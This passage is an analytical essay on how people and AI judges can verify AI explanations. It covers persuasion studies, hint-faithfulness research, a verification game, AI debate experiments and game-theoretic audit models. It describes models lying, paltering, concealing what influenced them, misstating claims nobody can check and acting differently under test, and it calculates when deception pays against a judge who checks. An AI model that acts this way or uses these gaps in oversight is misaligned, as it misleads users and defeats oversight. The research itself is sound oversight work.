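Receivers in the urn experiment were given the rules, the number of draws and feedback. People talking to a chatbot usually have none of these. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

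| Study | Model and instructions | Participants | Change in belief, AI arguing for | Change in belief, AI arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

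When the AI was free to lie, it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. People could therefore learn almost nothing about which side was right from how convincing they found the AI. Participants in Studies 1 and 2 rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The only sign that the truth had an advantage was in very large changes of belief. In Study 1, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

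Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, the model never did, often because it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which accounts for part of the reduction. When the model did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of what it had been in Study 2.

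False claims cannot account for most of the remaining effect. In each of the first three studies, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call the technique paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The model can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or pair two true claims to imply a false one.

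The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is weaker than the comparisons within each study, because the researchers recruited the samples separately and the participants in Study 3 were on average about eleven years younger. They also did not preregister Study 3. But within Study 3 they assigned the two sides at random, and the arguments against the theories clearly had the larger effect.

Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people and again allowed the models to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims, at 40.7%, compared with 82.1% for Grok and 88.6%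 for Gemini.

Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

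At the end of every conversation that had promoted a theory, a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In Studies 1 and 2, belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. A second AI can supply omitted facts in the same way, but only if it has them or can find them.

Like verifiable evidence, an instruction to be truthful rules out some of the messages that would support a wrong answer. In Study 3, this left the model with less to say for a false theory, and sometimes with nothing. Both also let the model choose which true statements to make.

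The engineer and the participant in Study 3 differ in what they can know. The engineer can rerun a test without trusting the model. The participant could not check a claim during the conversation and did not know that the model had been told to be accurate. Protection against false claims depended on the developer giving that instruction, the model following it, and the model being right about what was true. The participant also could not conclude that the model had shown its strongest evidence, because the participant did not know what evidence it had to choose from.

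The model could show the engineer one passing test out of ten and still follow an instruction to make only true claims. An instruction to report every test would forbid this, but to check whether the model had obeyed, she would need a log that it cannot edit.

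## Explanations that can be checked only in part

Most AI explanations mix claims that a judge can check with claims that the judge has to take on trust. A complete test log would show the engineer how often the model's diagnosis failed, but the rest of the model's page is harder to confirm. It might include quotations from the program's documentation, a step-by-step argument from the code to the fault, an estimate that the diagnosis is 95% likely to be correct, and a description of how the model reached it.

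### What a judge can check

| Part of the explanation | What the judge can check | What the judge takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation or citation | The source exists and contains the words | The passage supports the claim, and the rest of the source doesn't contradict it |
| Runnable test | The result | The test bears on the question, and the model has not hidden failed tests |
| Step in a derivation | The step follows from earlier ones | The starting assumptions are true |
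| Stated confidence | How often past answers with that confidence were correct | This answer is as reliable as those |
| Account of the model's own reasoning | The facts it mentions about the code | These facts led the model to its answer |

The judge may not have time to check every claim, even when all of them are checkable. Suppose the model's argument has ten steps, and that a wrong diagnosis always has exactly one faulty step while a correct one has none. If the engineer checks three steps at random, she misses the faulty one seven times in ten. Finding no fault therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises her probability that the diagnosis is correct from 0.7 to 0.77. That is still below the acceptance threshold of 0.8, so she has to check five steps and find no fault before she can accept the diagnosis.

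A judge cannot check a model's stated confidence from a single answer. If a model gives a diagnosis with 95% confidence and the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the stated confidence may still have been accurate, since it implies an error in one case out of twenty.

### What drove the answer

The model's account of its own reasoning is the hardest part to check. Suppose the engineer says in her question that a senior colleague blames the memory routine. She would want to know if the model followed that hint, because its diagnosis would then add little to the colleague's opinion. Researchers can test whether models report such influences by planting hints themselves.

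Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out "thinking" text before the answer the user sees. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. For the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to, Young searched the thinking text and the visible answer for words associated with the hint.

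| Where words associated with the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the visible answers gave no sign of the hint. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint determined the answer, and assumes that answers not determined by a hint never mention one. That chance falls only to 40% if the judge reads the answer and finds no mention of a hint, but it would fall to 11% if the judge read the thinking text and found none.

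Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in their thinking text. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases. The type of hint mattered too. Models that followed a professor's opinion cited it in both the thinking text and the answer 59% of the time, but their answers usually didn't mention following an earlier answer or using information they should not have had.

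These percentages are rough. Words on Young's list such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent" also occur in ordinary reasoning, and the thinking text is more likely to contain them because it is much longer than the answer. Some models may also have chosen the hinted option without being influenced by the hint. The choice of measure also matters in related work. *Lie to Me* (2026) classified 69.7% of stated reasoning as faithful with one method and 82.6% with another. But hints appeared in the answer and not in the thinking text so rarely that the direction of the gap seems secure.

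Thinking text is also incomplete. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can shift a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint. The hint may slightly bias many sentences that each look reasonable. To find where the influence enters, the researchers rerun the model from different points in its reasoning and compare the answers.

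The engineer can run a simpler version of this test by removing her colleague's opinion from the question, asking again several times, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. This tells her more than asking the model whether the opinion influenced it.

Young suggests that models leave out the hint because training rewards only the final answer, not because they intend to deceive.

### Two language models and a limited number of checks

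In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein tested how language models behave when the receiver can check only some claims. Their game, MixTalk, gives the sender private information about 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about and adds a short persuasive statement. The sender benefits when the receiver's estimates are accurate for some attributes and as high as possible for others.

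The receiver can check half of the attributes with tools, some of which are unreliable. Each check lowers the receiver's payoff, and the number of checks is capped at two to eight, depending on the version. The receiver then estimates every attribute. If a fully reliable tool contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses everything it would have gained from persuasion. Making claims, true or false, also lowers the sender's payoff.

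The researchers built 30 environments by combining two sizes, five sets of rules and three stories: recruitment, medical insurance claims and used-car sales. Five models played both roles, with every sender facing every receiver. The results for receivers with 12 attributes were:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
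| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

All five were about equally accurate, so almost all the difference in payoff came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than three times as much as GPT-5-mini, but its estimates were no better. In a later test, the researchers told Grok how often the tournament's best receivers had checked each kind of claim, and suggested a spending limit. With 24 attributes, Grok's spending on checks fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%.

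As senders, GPT-5-mini, Grok and Kimi misstated attributes nobody could check more than those the receiver could check. GPT-4.1-mini made almost no false claims about either. Kimi often made false claims and did well with 12 attributes, but it did less well with 24, where receivers caught its false claims more often.

Two other versions of the game, both with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, were designed to isolate the effect of checking. One removed all the tools and made claims free, which turned the game into cheap talk. In the other, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender disclosed.

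| Version | What the sender did | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Made many more false claims | Lowest |
| Some claims checkable | Mixed false claims with omissions | Middle |
| Disclosed values always true | Rarely lied, but left out unfavourable attributes | Highest |

The two economic theories suggest this ordering, but the result comes from a single pair of models. The cheap-talk version also made claims free as well as removing the tools. Free claims encourage a sender to say more, so part of the rise in false claims may not be due to the missing tools.

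### How often the judge has to check

A check that is too weak to serve as evidence can still deter lying. Suppose again that the model gains 1 when the engineer accepts its answer and 0 when it withdraws the answer. If she checks an endorsed answer and finds that it is wrong, she rejects it and the model loses P. When she checks endorsed answers with probability x, defending a wrong answer gives the model an average of

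(1 − x) × 1 − x × P = 1 − x(1 + P).

This is zero when x = 1/(1 + P). With P = 4, the model gains nothing by lying once the engineer checks one endorsed answer in five. In the ten-step argument, she can deter the model by checking two random steps, because she then finds the faulty step 20% of the time. She needed to check five when her only evidence was that the checked steps had passed. Checking two is enough only if the model knows that its answer is wrong and expects the penalty.

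Suppose a full check costs the engineer 0.2. If she commits to checking one endorsed answer in five, or very slightly more, the model withdraws all its wrong answers. She accepts every correct one and pays for a few checks, which leaves her with about

0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67.

If the judge checked every answer herself, she would get only 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The model's endorsement still takes no effort to write, but she can now infer from it that the answer is correct.

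### When the judge cannot promise to check

Once the model withdraws every wrong answer, the engineer's checks find no errors, and she saves 0.2 for each check she skips. But if she stops checking, the model has no reason to withdraw wrong answers. Neither behaviour is stable unless she is bound by her promise. In equilibrium, she checks some endorsed answers and the model defends some wrong ones.

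Let w be the probability that an endorsed answer is wrong. Accepting it without a check gives her (1 − w) − 4w, or 1 − 5w. Checking it first gives her (1 − w) − 0.2, because she then accepts only if it is correct. The two are equal when w = 0.05. The model endorses all its correct answers and a share d of its wrong ones, so

0.3d / (0.7 + 0.3d) = 0.05,

which gives d = 0.12. The model therefore still defends about 12% of its wrong answers. The engineer checks one endorsed answer in five, which makes the model indifferent between defending a wrong answer and withdrawing it. Her average payoff is 0.55, only a little more than the 0.5 she would get by checking everything.

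| Cost of a check | Wrong answers the model defends | Engineer's payoff without commitment | If she checks every answer | If she commits to checking one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 12% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 58% | 0 | −0.10 | 0.59 |

The penalty P does not appear in the calculation of d, so raising it does not reduce lying. If P rose from 4 to 19, the engineer would check less often, only one endorsed answer in twenty, but the model would still defend 12% of its wrong answers and her payoff would still be 0.55. Making checks easier does reduce lying.

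*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) applies the same principle to a receiver who checks only when the effort of checking is no greater than the value of learning the state. For an engineer who would otherwise accept the answer, that value is four times the probability that it is wrong. The value is 0.8 when she thinks the answer is 80% likely to be correct, and 0.2 when she thinks it is 95% likely. An explanation that convinces her the answer is 97% likely to be correct therefore also leads her not to check it. If fluent writing easily sways her, she will not check the answers that have misled her.

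Her company could make the promise binding by having software randomly choose which answers to check, so that no engineer decides case by case. This may also be necessary because checking benefits other people. Suppose a thousand engineers use the same model, and it cannot distinguish between them. An engineer who stops checking saves herself the work and hardly changes the model's behaviour, but if they all stop, its endorsements become worthless to everyone.

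Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does better by delegating without checking, but everyone does worse when all users do this. Users who check may also fall behind colleagues who produce more by not checking. Hila expects talk within small groups to help, because colleagues can hold one another to agreed standards, but thinks larger populations will need institutions to impose audits and penalties. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on how often people check. The dilemma is milder with the engineer's payoffs than in Hila's account, because someone who checks every answer still gets 0.5 even if nobody else checks.

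### Choosing which claim to check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one of two facts and a speaker who always wants acceptance. In one example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if the applicant did well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to call just one former employer. An applicant who did well in only one job will be hired if the applicant chooses whom to call. If the employer first hears the applicant's claims about both jobs and then picks which former employer to call at random, that applicant is hired half the time.

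Glazer and Rubinstein consider three applicants: one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. They prove that, under any rule, the employer's probabilities of making a mistake with these three add up to at least 1. With random checking, the employer always hires the strong applicant, and the total is split between the two weaker ones.

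Letting the speaker choose what the listener checks is sometimes better. Suppose each of two qualities is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if they add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the same quality makes a mistake in a quarter of cases, as does one who checks one of the speaker's claims at random. Accepting whenever the speaker can show that either quality is at least 2/3 reduces this to a sixth, the lowest possible rate.

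The listener in this theory doesn't need to commit to the best rule. Unlike the engineer, this listener saves nothing by skipping a check, because the theory limits how many facts the listener can check.

Ball and Gao (2025) show in *Checking Cheap Talk* that even a seller who always wants a sale can influence a buyer by suggesting what to check. Suppose a model's diagnosis rests on three claims, each independently true half the time, and an engineer can check only one. She accepts the diagnosis if that claim holds. If she picks a claim at random, she accepts half the time. If the model directs her to the strongest claim, she accepts seven times in eight, because that claim holds unless all three are false.

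The model's suggestion of which claim to check can help the judge too. Suppose her payoff from acting on a diagnosis is the share of its claims that are true, minus 0.4. She gets an average of 0.15 by checking the claim the model suggests and 0.13 by checking one at random. But if the amount subtracted is more than 4/9, the arrangement no longer works, because she would do better to check a claim the model did not suggest.

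A random check can reveal more than the single fact it covers, because the sender doesn't know which claim the receiver will check. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) proves that a receiver who checks one dimension at random can often learn everything the sender knows. This result depends on how the sender's payoff varies with the receiver's beliefs, and Ball and Gao note that their model of a yes-or-no purchase does not meet the condition.

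If the judge knows where interests differ, a targeted check may work better than a random one. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2023), in *Explanations with a Purpose*, consider a regulator who sees only a simple summary of a lender's credit-scoring algorithm. The regulator and the lender agree on how much a past default should count but disagree on how much a home-equity loan should. A summary that explains as much of the algorithm as possible may describe the effect of past defaults and miss the disagreement. A summary of how the algorithm treats home-equity loans lets the regulator correct that treatment. Similarly, if the model gains from selling a large repair, the engineer should check its claim that a small one would not work, even if that claim is only one line in a ten-page explanation.

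### What lying costs the sender

Random audits are one source of the lying costs in Kartik's game, where the sender exaggerates despite them. Suppose again that the engineer chooses how much to rely on an answer and the model wants her to rely on it by b = 0.12 more than she should. Suppose also that exaggerating by e lowers the model's payoff by k × e². In the range where each state still has its own report, a slightly higher report raises the model's payoff by about 2b per unit of extra reliance and lowers it by 2ke per unit of extra exaggeration. These effects balance when e = b/k, and the exaggeration rises towards this level as the state rises. The level is 0.12 when k is 1 and 0.03 when k is 4.

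The judge corrects for the exaggeration, but the model has to keep exaggerating, because the judge would also correct an honest report downward and rely on the answer too little. The model still gives the same report in all of the highest states, because stated confidence cannot exceed 100%.

In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) combines a report that takes effort to falsify with a remark that takes none. For example, a sales agent might submit a demand forecast and tell the manager, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." When falsifying the report takes very little effort, every agent can submit the highest forecast while the remarks still separate good prospects from bad ones. Similarly, an engineer who sees 99% confidence on every answer from an AI might still learn something from the wording, but only if the engineer and the AI have partly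 shared interests.

### Track records

Scoring a model's stated confidence once the truth is known can also penalize exaggeration. One option is the Brier score used in the COVID-19 experiment, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, stating 0.8 gives 0.22, and stating 0.95 gives 0.27. The honest number is always best if only the score matters.

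But the model may also gain from acceptance. Suppose the engineer accepts any answer with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and acceptance is worth 1 to the model. If the model raises its stated confidence from 0.7 to 0.8, it gains acceptance and worsens its score by only 0.01, so the score would need a weight of at least 100 to prevent this. If the model knows its answer is wrong, stating 0.8 worsens its score by 0.64, so a weight of 1.6 is enough. Scoring therefore prevents large lies much more easily than small exaggerations near the threshold.

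An adviser also has reason to protect a good record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses advisers of uncertain motives who become credible by giving accurate and valuable information. Such an adviser may later gain by using that reputation to get a lie believed.

For example, suppose the engineer stops accepting answers for good once she catches the model defending a wrong one. An honest model gets seven answers in ten accepted, and each later question matters 0.9 times as much to it as the one before. Its future acceptances are worth

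0.7 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 6.3.

Defending a wrong answer gains the model 1 now and puts 6.3 at risk, so this benefits the model on average only if the chance of discovery is below 1/6.3, or about 16%. But if having one unusually important answer accepted were worth 10, the model would gain by lying even if discovery were certain.

The chance of discovering a wrong answer is zero if nobody can ever check the question. A model can therefore answer a thousand checkable questions honestly and still defend every wrong answer to the uncheckable ones. Despite its perfect record, its endorsement of an uncheckable answer would leave the engineer's prior at 0.7. Questions with known answers may also be easier than the ones she needs help with, and a model may behave differently when it recognises them as tests, as the experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest.

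The judge can reduce these problems by scoring answers that were uncheckable when the model gave them but can be checked later. If the model cannot predict which answers those will be, it risks being caught if it misleads her on any of them. This still leaves out questions whose answers never become known.

A model that gave a wrong answer may have made an honest mistake, so discovering the error does not show that it lied. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, therefore assume that receivers later get a noisy signal of what the sender knew at the time. They find that concern for future credibility can fully replace a binding promise only when the sender's best promise would be an honest one. Earlier, the model got its highest acceptance rate by endorsing every correct answer and 7/12 of the wrong ones. That rule is not honest, so concern for future credibility could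 not fully replace a binding promise to follow it.

Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser less informative. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but doesn't want to seem biased. If a biased adviser would give a certain recommendation, an honest one may avoid it even when it is right. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. Similarly, a model penalised in training for seeming too eager to please might withdraw correct answers that agree with the user.

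### What a penalty is for a model

A human consultant who loses a client loses income, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. When an engineer stops using the model, her conversation ends and the model does not change. The value P has to describe something that affects how the model behaves.

In MixTalk, the penalty was a scoring rule stated in the prompt, and the models had not been trained on those scores. They still adjusted to what the receiver could check, so a stated penalty can have some effect. But a model that was rewarded in training for getting its answers accepted may give little weight to such a rule. In the debate-training experiment described earlier, models came to ignore instructions that conflicted with their rewards.

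A penalty during training has a more direct effect. A developer might give the model a reward of 1 for each acceptance and −4 for each wrong answer that a check exposes. If the developer checks more than a fifth of endorsed answers, defending wrong answers lowers the average reward, so training favours withdrawing them. Fines or lost customers can have a similar effect, but only if they lead the developer to change the model or how it operates. Hila warns that developers may gain more users by making outputs seem trustworthy than by making them easy to check.

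Training can penalise only the lies that someone catches. If checks always cover quotations and test results but never the model's account of its own reasoning, the model gets the highest reward by quoting accurately and describing whatever reasoning judges like best. The engineer could then find that every quotation is genuine and wrongly conclude that she can trust the rest of the explanation.

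## Adding a second AI with opposed interests

An engineer who can check only the quotations and test results in an explanation could ask a second AI to attack the rest. Suppose this critic gets a payoff of 1 if the engineer rejects the model's answer and 0 if she accepts it, so it gains exactly when the model loses. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) notes that a long-standing belief that competition brings out information underlies adversarial courts and the protection of free speech.

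### Two opposed assurances

Suppose the model and the critic both know whether the answer is correct, but neither can offer anything the engineer can check. The model will tell her that the answer is correct and the critic will tell her that it is wrong, whichever is true.

The judge could accept only answers that the critic concedes are correct, but then the critic would never concede, and no other rule works either.

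1. The engineer's rule gives a probability of acceptance for each pair of messages. The model wants this probability to be high and the critic wants it to be low, whether the answer is correct or wrong. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in both states.
2. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same payoffs. Correct and wrong answers therefore win acceptance with the same probability, A.
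3. As with a single model that always wants acceptance, the engineer can therefore do no better than decide on her prior alone.

Extra rounds of argument don't help, because a longer exchange is still a zero-sum game with the same payoffs in both states.

This doesn't contradict the COVID-19 experiment, in which debate improved people's judgments, because the debaters there had reference articles to cite.

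### Evidence that one side wants to show

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can withhold evidence but not fake it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the central condition, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some sender benefits from having that state known. Two directly opposed senders meet this condition on a yes-or-no question, because the model benefits from having the truth known when its answer is correct, and the critic benefits when the answer is wrong.

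The engineer then needs much less skill in interpreting silence. In the earlier example, the quality of an answer was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and a credulous judge took silence to mean 0.5. A model facing that judge proves a quality of 0.6 or 0.8 and hides the other two, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.025. A critic that benefits from less reliance will prove a quality of 0.2 or 0.4, because both are below 0.5. The judge then learns the quality in every case, and the error falls to zero, even though the judge is as credulous as before.

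According to Milgrom and Roberts, a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition. For other judges, competition is not generally enough, but strongly opposed interests reduce how much they have to know and how carefully they have to reason about motives. Two models that both benefit from more reliance would not help the credulous judge, since neither would prove a quality of 0.2.

A critic can also help when evidence is sometimes missing. When the model could prove the quality of its answer only 60% of the time, it hid poor results among the answers that had no proof, and the judge estimated the quality of an answer shown without proof at 0.41. If the critic has the same evidence as the model, one of them will show any proof that exists. Silence from both then means that there is no proof, so the judge correctly estimates 0.5. The mean squared error falls from 0.030 to 0.020,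 and the judge no longer marks down good answers without proof on the suspicion that the model is hiding something.

The engineer may also have much less to check. In the ten-step argument, she had to find five random steps sound before she could accept the diagnosis. If one step is faulty, a critic that knows which one will name it. If the diagnosis is correct, the critic will still name a step, but that step will be sound. She learns nothing from the objection alone, because this critic objects to every answer, but she can tell whether the diagnosis is correct by checking the step the critic names. If checking every step lowers her payoff by 0.2 and checking one step lowers it by a tenth of that, she gets 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68 per answer, compared with 0.5 for checking every step.

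### What the critic has to find

All of this assumes that the critic has the evidence. A critic might be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to say which step fails, and then it can only assert that there is an error.

Suppose the model now answers that the compression program never damages a file, which a single damaged file would refute. Let r be the probability that the critic finds such a file when one exists. If the engineer accepts whenever the critic produces no file, she gets on average, with the same prior and payoffs as before,

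0.7 − 4 × 0.3 × (1 − r) = 1.2r − 0.5.

This is positive only if r is above 5/12, or about 0.42. She needed the same probability of honesty before she could act on a model's bare endorsement, because a critic that finds the file has the same effect as an honest model withdrawing the answer. With r at 0.9, she gets 0.58 per answer, even though nobody has proved that the program is sound.

If the judge is unsure whether the AIs hold any evidence, a second AI with the same interests as the first may be more useful than an opponent. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2013 result by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee that the judge may do best with two senders who share the same extreme preference. For example, suppose the model can prove 60% of its correct answers. The engineer could add a second advocate, which independently finds proofs for 60% of correct answers, or a critic, which finds disproofs for 60%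 of wrong ones.

| Prior | Model alone | With a second advocate | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

At a prior of 0.7, the engineer already rejects every unproved answer, so the critic only gives her reasons to reject answers she would reject anyway. At 0.95, she accepts unproved answers by default, and the critic leads her to reject some of the bad ones.

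The critic must also be able to produce evidence about the model's answer, not just promote its own answer. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If both companies reveal, each sells to 34% of customers, compared with 25% if both stay silent. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%, because the customers who buy the better-looking drug all choose the rival's when the revealed drug proves weak. So both stay silent. If each company could also reveal how well the other's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

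Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no sender can drown out another with useless messages. Real judges may lack the patience this requires, as the success of overlong critiques in the debate-training experiment suggests.

### One pass against one failure

In the example of the engineer's fault diagnosis, the model chose a single pass from ten tests, which was almost worthless to her as evidence. A critic that saw the same ten results could counter this selection by showing her one failure.

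If a correct diagnosis never fails a test, one failure proves a diagnosis wrong, however many tests the two AIs ran. A wrong diagnosis almost always fails at least one of ten tests, so the engineer can accept whenever the critic shows no failure and get almost the full 0.70.

But in the original example, a correct diagnosis fails each test with probability 0.1. The chance that it fails at least one of ten is

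1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

The critic can therefore show a genuine failure for about 65% of correct diagnoses and nearly all wrong ones. The table shows the results if the engineer accepts a diagnosis only when the critic has no failure to show.

| Tests the critic chooses from | Correct diagnoses with a failure to show | Posterior after a failure | Posterior if there is none | Value to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
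| 1 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.49 | above 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.60 | above 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.70 | above 0.99 | 0.00 |

With fifty tests to choose from, the model can always show one that passes, and the critic can almost always show one that fails. Both results are genuine and the engineer can repeat both tests, but she learns no more from them than if the model and the critic had simply made opposite claims.

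The judge also has to know how many tests the critic ran. Suppose her prior that the answer is correct is 0.9. If the critic ran one test and it failed, her posterior is 0.56 and she should reject the answer. If the critic picked the failure from ten tests, her posterior is 0.85 and she should accept it.

Letting both sides show as many results as they like removes this difficulty. The model shows every pass and the critic shows every failure, so she sees the complete log. She gets 0.68 per answer and no longer needs to know in advance how many tests there were.

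This works only if both sides draw on the same tests. Suppose the diagnosis is correct, the model runs ten tests, and the critic runs a hundred others. The model can show about nine passes and the critic about ten failures. An engineer who takes these results at face value divides her odds that the diagnosis is correct by more than 14,000 and rejects it. If she knew the critic had run a hundred tests, she would infer the other ninety had passed and accept the diagnosis. A critic with more computing power than the model can therefore mislead her, just as the model could on its own.

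Correct programs also fail tests because the tests are wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used AI reviewers to audit a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks and found problems in the instructions or tests of 646. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its test expected one date fewer. A critic could truthfully report that a correct program fails this test.

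### An experiment with weaker judges

For their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more reliable answer keys. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer how coloured grids change. A model wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, stated whether it agreed. Both argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden document to quote.

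The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the model defended its own solution and there was no critic.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. In the table, arrows run from results without a critic to results with one.

| Model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Wrong solutions accepted (share of all solutions) | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself |
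|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

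The gains in the first three pairings were statistically significant and came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. These judges hardly ever rejected a correct solution, with or without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in the successful pairings also kept checking the work themselves, while the judges in the other two often just summarised what the critic had said. The evidence on checking comes from an AI reviewer that labelled samples of the transcripts, and no person has yet confirmed its labels.

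Two of the programming debates show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree from a given number of points so that certain sizes added up to a given total. The critic argued that the program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. The judge worked through a new case with three points and a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and correctly rejected the program. In the other debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

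A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict from the critic's opening statement alone as from the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. For the Claude pairing, the short version cost about $0.76 per puzzle and the full debate $1.55. This is weak evidence about debate as a training method, since the solver's replies helped in the earlier training experiment with a weakened judge.

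### How far this supports the theory

The results fit the condition that the critic must have evidence the judge lacks. A further test supports this more directly than the comparison between pairings. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, and the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge caught more errors without help, so the critic had less to add. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also reduced the benefit, from 14.0 points to 7.3.

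The theory also explains why a second advocate is a poor substitute for a critic here. Elasky and colleagues tried two models that each wrote and defended their own solution without seeing the other's. Compared with one such model, this made no clear difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Each advocate provided information only about its own solution, just as the drug companies did with their own products.

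However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would make debate fail. Carro and colleagues' result with a small model does suggest that debate can harm weak judges.

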